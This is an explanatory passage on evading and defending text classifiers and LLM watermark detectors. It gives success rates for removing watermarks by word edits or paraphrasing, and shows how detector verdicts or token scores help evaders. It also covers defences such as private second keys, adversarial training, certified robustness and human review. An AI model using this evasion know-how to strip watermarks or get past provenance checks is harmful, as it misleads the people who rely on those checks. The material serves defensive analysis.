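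*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compares evaders who have no detector, a detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict, or a detector that scores every token. It uses 1,000 answers from a language model, averaging about 360 tokens. The evaders either changed up to 10% of the text by editing words or had another model rephrase all of it. The table shows how often they removed the watermark, for two designs with one or two keys.

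| Watermark | Word edits: no detector | Verdict | Token scores | Rephrasing: no detector | Verdict | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Maryland, one key | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Maryland, two keys | 34.4% | 40.4% | 98.7% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 100% |

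A detector's operator has a strong reason to return only a verdict. Seeing the verdict raised evaders' success by at most 6 points when they edited words and 11 when they rephrased, while seeing token scores raised it by as much as 91 points. A single overall score reveals nearly as much as token scores, because the evader can compare the text's score with and without a given word.

Evaders used the classifier's verdict mainly to decide when to stop. Those with a verdict stopped at the first success and so changed the text about 15% less, on an automatic measure, than those without one. Hiding the verdict would therefore have left rephrasing almost as effective, though somewhat more damaging to the text.

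A verdict may help an evader more against an ordinary classifier than against a watermark detector. A watermark's evidence is spread over hundreds of tokens, while a film review's label may depend on one adjective. The evaders in this study also picked words at random to edit and used the verdict only to decide when to stop. LimeAttack also uses labels to choose the words, and it flipped about a third more labels that way than by picking words at random.

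#### A second test that the evader can't query

Milis and colleagues also tested a way to give feedback without revealing everything. They split the watermark between two keys and published a detector for only one, while the operator's own detector uses both. The next table shows results for evaders who changed random words one at a time and could edit up to 40% of the words.

| When the evader stops | Passes the public detector | Passes the operator's detector |
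|---|---|---|
| At the first passing verdict | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| After twice as many edits | 93.4% | 54.5% |
| After three times as many edits | 94.9% | 69.3% |
| After using the whole edit budget, with no verdict | 91.8% | 77.0% |

Evaders who stopped at the first success nearly always passed the public test but failed the private one. They had moved the text just past the public detector's boundary, which left enough evidence for the stronger private detector to catch it. Evaders who kept editing usually passed the private test too, but they had to make far more changes.

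An operator of a text filter could try answering immediately with one classifier and checking the post later with another. This would work better the more their errors differ, but attacks with substitute models show that two classifiers trained for the same task often make the same mistakes.

Milis and colleagues also suggest limiting queries, or answering at random when a text is close to the threshold, but they don't test either idea. Random answers suit a public detector that only informs people, but they are less suitable for a filter that publishes whatever passes. An even coin flip would let half of the borderline texts through on the first try, and more if their writers tried again.

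### Training on attacked texts

The other approach is to make the classifier harder to fool with a small edit. Adversarial training generates altered texts that fool the model, labels them with the original class, and adds them to the training data. In its standard form, it looks for the model weights θ that minimise

average over texts x of [ max over x′ in N(x) of J(f_θ(x′), y) ].

N(x) is the set of permitted edits to x, y is the true class, and J is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted edit can cause, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce it. A 200-character text has too many possible edits to check them all, so an attack such as HotFlip approximates the worst case. The model is then trained mainly against the edits that attack can find.

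This explains why the results vary so much. Retraining greatly weakened Xu and colleagues' single-word attack, but it barely helped against Pruthi and colleagues' typos, which could fall on words the model hadn't seen misspelt. Howe and colleagues' training against gibberish at the end of a text gave no reliable protection against gibberish at the beginning.

In the first two studies, retraining cost at most 1 point of accuracy on ordinary texts, but even a small loss matters if attacks are rare. Suppose the retraining costs 1 point and prevents 49% of attacks, as the drop from 82.7% to 33.7% in Xu and colleagues' test on news stories implies, and both kinds of error do equal damage. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, the operator breaks even when

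0.49 · p = 0.01 · (1 − p),

which gives p = 2%. Below that share, the retrained model makes more new mistakes than it prevents. The calculation leaves out the cost of training and assumes that attackers keep using the same attack. For typos, correcting the spelling before classification did much better than retraining, as long as attackers kept to the corrector's rules.

### Proofs against a fixed number of edits

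Certified robustness holds whichever attack someone uses, because a certificate for a text is a proof that no set of up to *k* edits can change its label. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced randomised deletion, which is one way to obtain a certificate for character edits.

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each character in each copy with probability *p*.
2. Have the classifier label every copy, and give the text the most common label.
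3. Let *m* be the share of copies with that label.

Now suppose that someone replaces *k* characters. In a share p^k of the copies, random deletion removes all *k* of them, so the copies of the original and altered texts are identical. Only the remaining 1 − p^k can receive different labels. The winning label's share therefore can't fall below m − (1 − p^k), and it stays in the majority if

m − (1 − p^k) > 1/2.

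The same bound covers insertions and deletions. For example, if p = 0.9 and 99% of the copies agree, six edits leave the winning label with at least 52% of the copies, while seven could reduce its share to 47%. The certificate therefore covers any six or fewer character edits.

Deletion leaves the classifier less text to work with. At *p* = 0.9, the 20 characters of "I hate this so much!" shrink to an average of two. Even if every copy gets the same label, the bound can't certify a single edit unless *p* is greater than one half, so the operator must delete more than half of each text on average. Labelling 1,000 copies also takes 1,000 times as much computation as labelling the text once. Because *m* is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

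A classifier can still label long inputs correctly after such heavy deletion. Huang and colleagues applied the method to program files and certified correct labels for 91% of them against changes of up to 128 bytes. By the formula, certifying against that many changes requires deleting more than 99.4% of the file. That leaves thousands of bytes of a large program, but only about one character of a 200-character film review.

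Certificates for text are much weaker. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher trained a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount with each character edit. They proved that the label stays correct under any single edit for 38.8% of news stories, and under any two edits for 13.9%. The other stories may also resist such edits, but there is no proof that they do. Robust encoding can guarantee the same label for every misspelling that stays within a word's group, but it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews by 8.5 points.

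A certificate for two character edits doesn't cover most synonym swaps, and it covers paraphrases even less often. Changing "best" to "preferable", as LBA did, takes at least six edits. The certificate also requires the label to stay the same when a small edit changes the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", so it can guarantee a wrong label. An operator worried about deliberate typos in short, standardised texts may find this acceptable, but in open discussion the certificate covers very few of the changes people can make.

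### Human review and appeal

Human reviewers should catch most valid evasions, but they can't read everything on a large service, so the operator has to choose which texts they see.

Texts just past the decision boundary are reasonable ones to review, because an attacker who stops at the first success often ends up there. Reviewing them won't catch every evasion. For example, the misspelling "aateurish" moved a BERT-type classifier from negative to 91% confidence in positive, well beyond any narrow band around the boundary. It is also useful to review groups of similar submissions in which the last one passed, since the reviewer can compare the blocked versions with the one that got through.

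Review also matters because most alarms may be false. Suppose a detector receives a million submissions a day, wrongly flags 1,000 of them (0.1%), and correctly flags 50 attacks. Fewer than 5% of its alarms would be genuine, and automatically banning every flagged account would punish 20 honest users for each attacker. At two minutes per case, checking all 1,050 would take 35 hours of work a day, which a large platform could staff but a volunteer forum probably couldn't.

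The operator also has to decide whether to show or hide a post while it waits for review. If the post stays visible, those few hours may be enough for a spammer, as with the phishing pages that remained accessible while analysts worked through their queue. If it is hidden, honest users have to wait for their harmless posts to appear. Hiding makes more sense for a suspected scam than for a rude film review.

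People make mistakes too. In the LimeAttack study, readers disagreed with the official label on nearly a fifth of the unaltered sentences. Where someone could lose an account, income or access to a service because of an error, one reviewer's opinion is weak grounds for a final decision, and a second person should handle the appeal.

An appeal lets an honest writer contest a mistake without repeatedly rewording the post. Appeals would remove some of the harmless resubmissions that make stateful detection hard to use, so the operator could set a lower threshold for similar texts. But people will appeal only if it's quicker than trying another wording.
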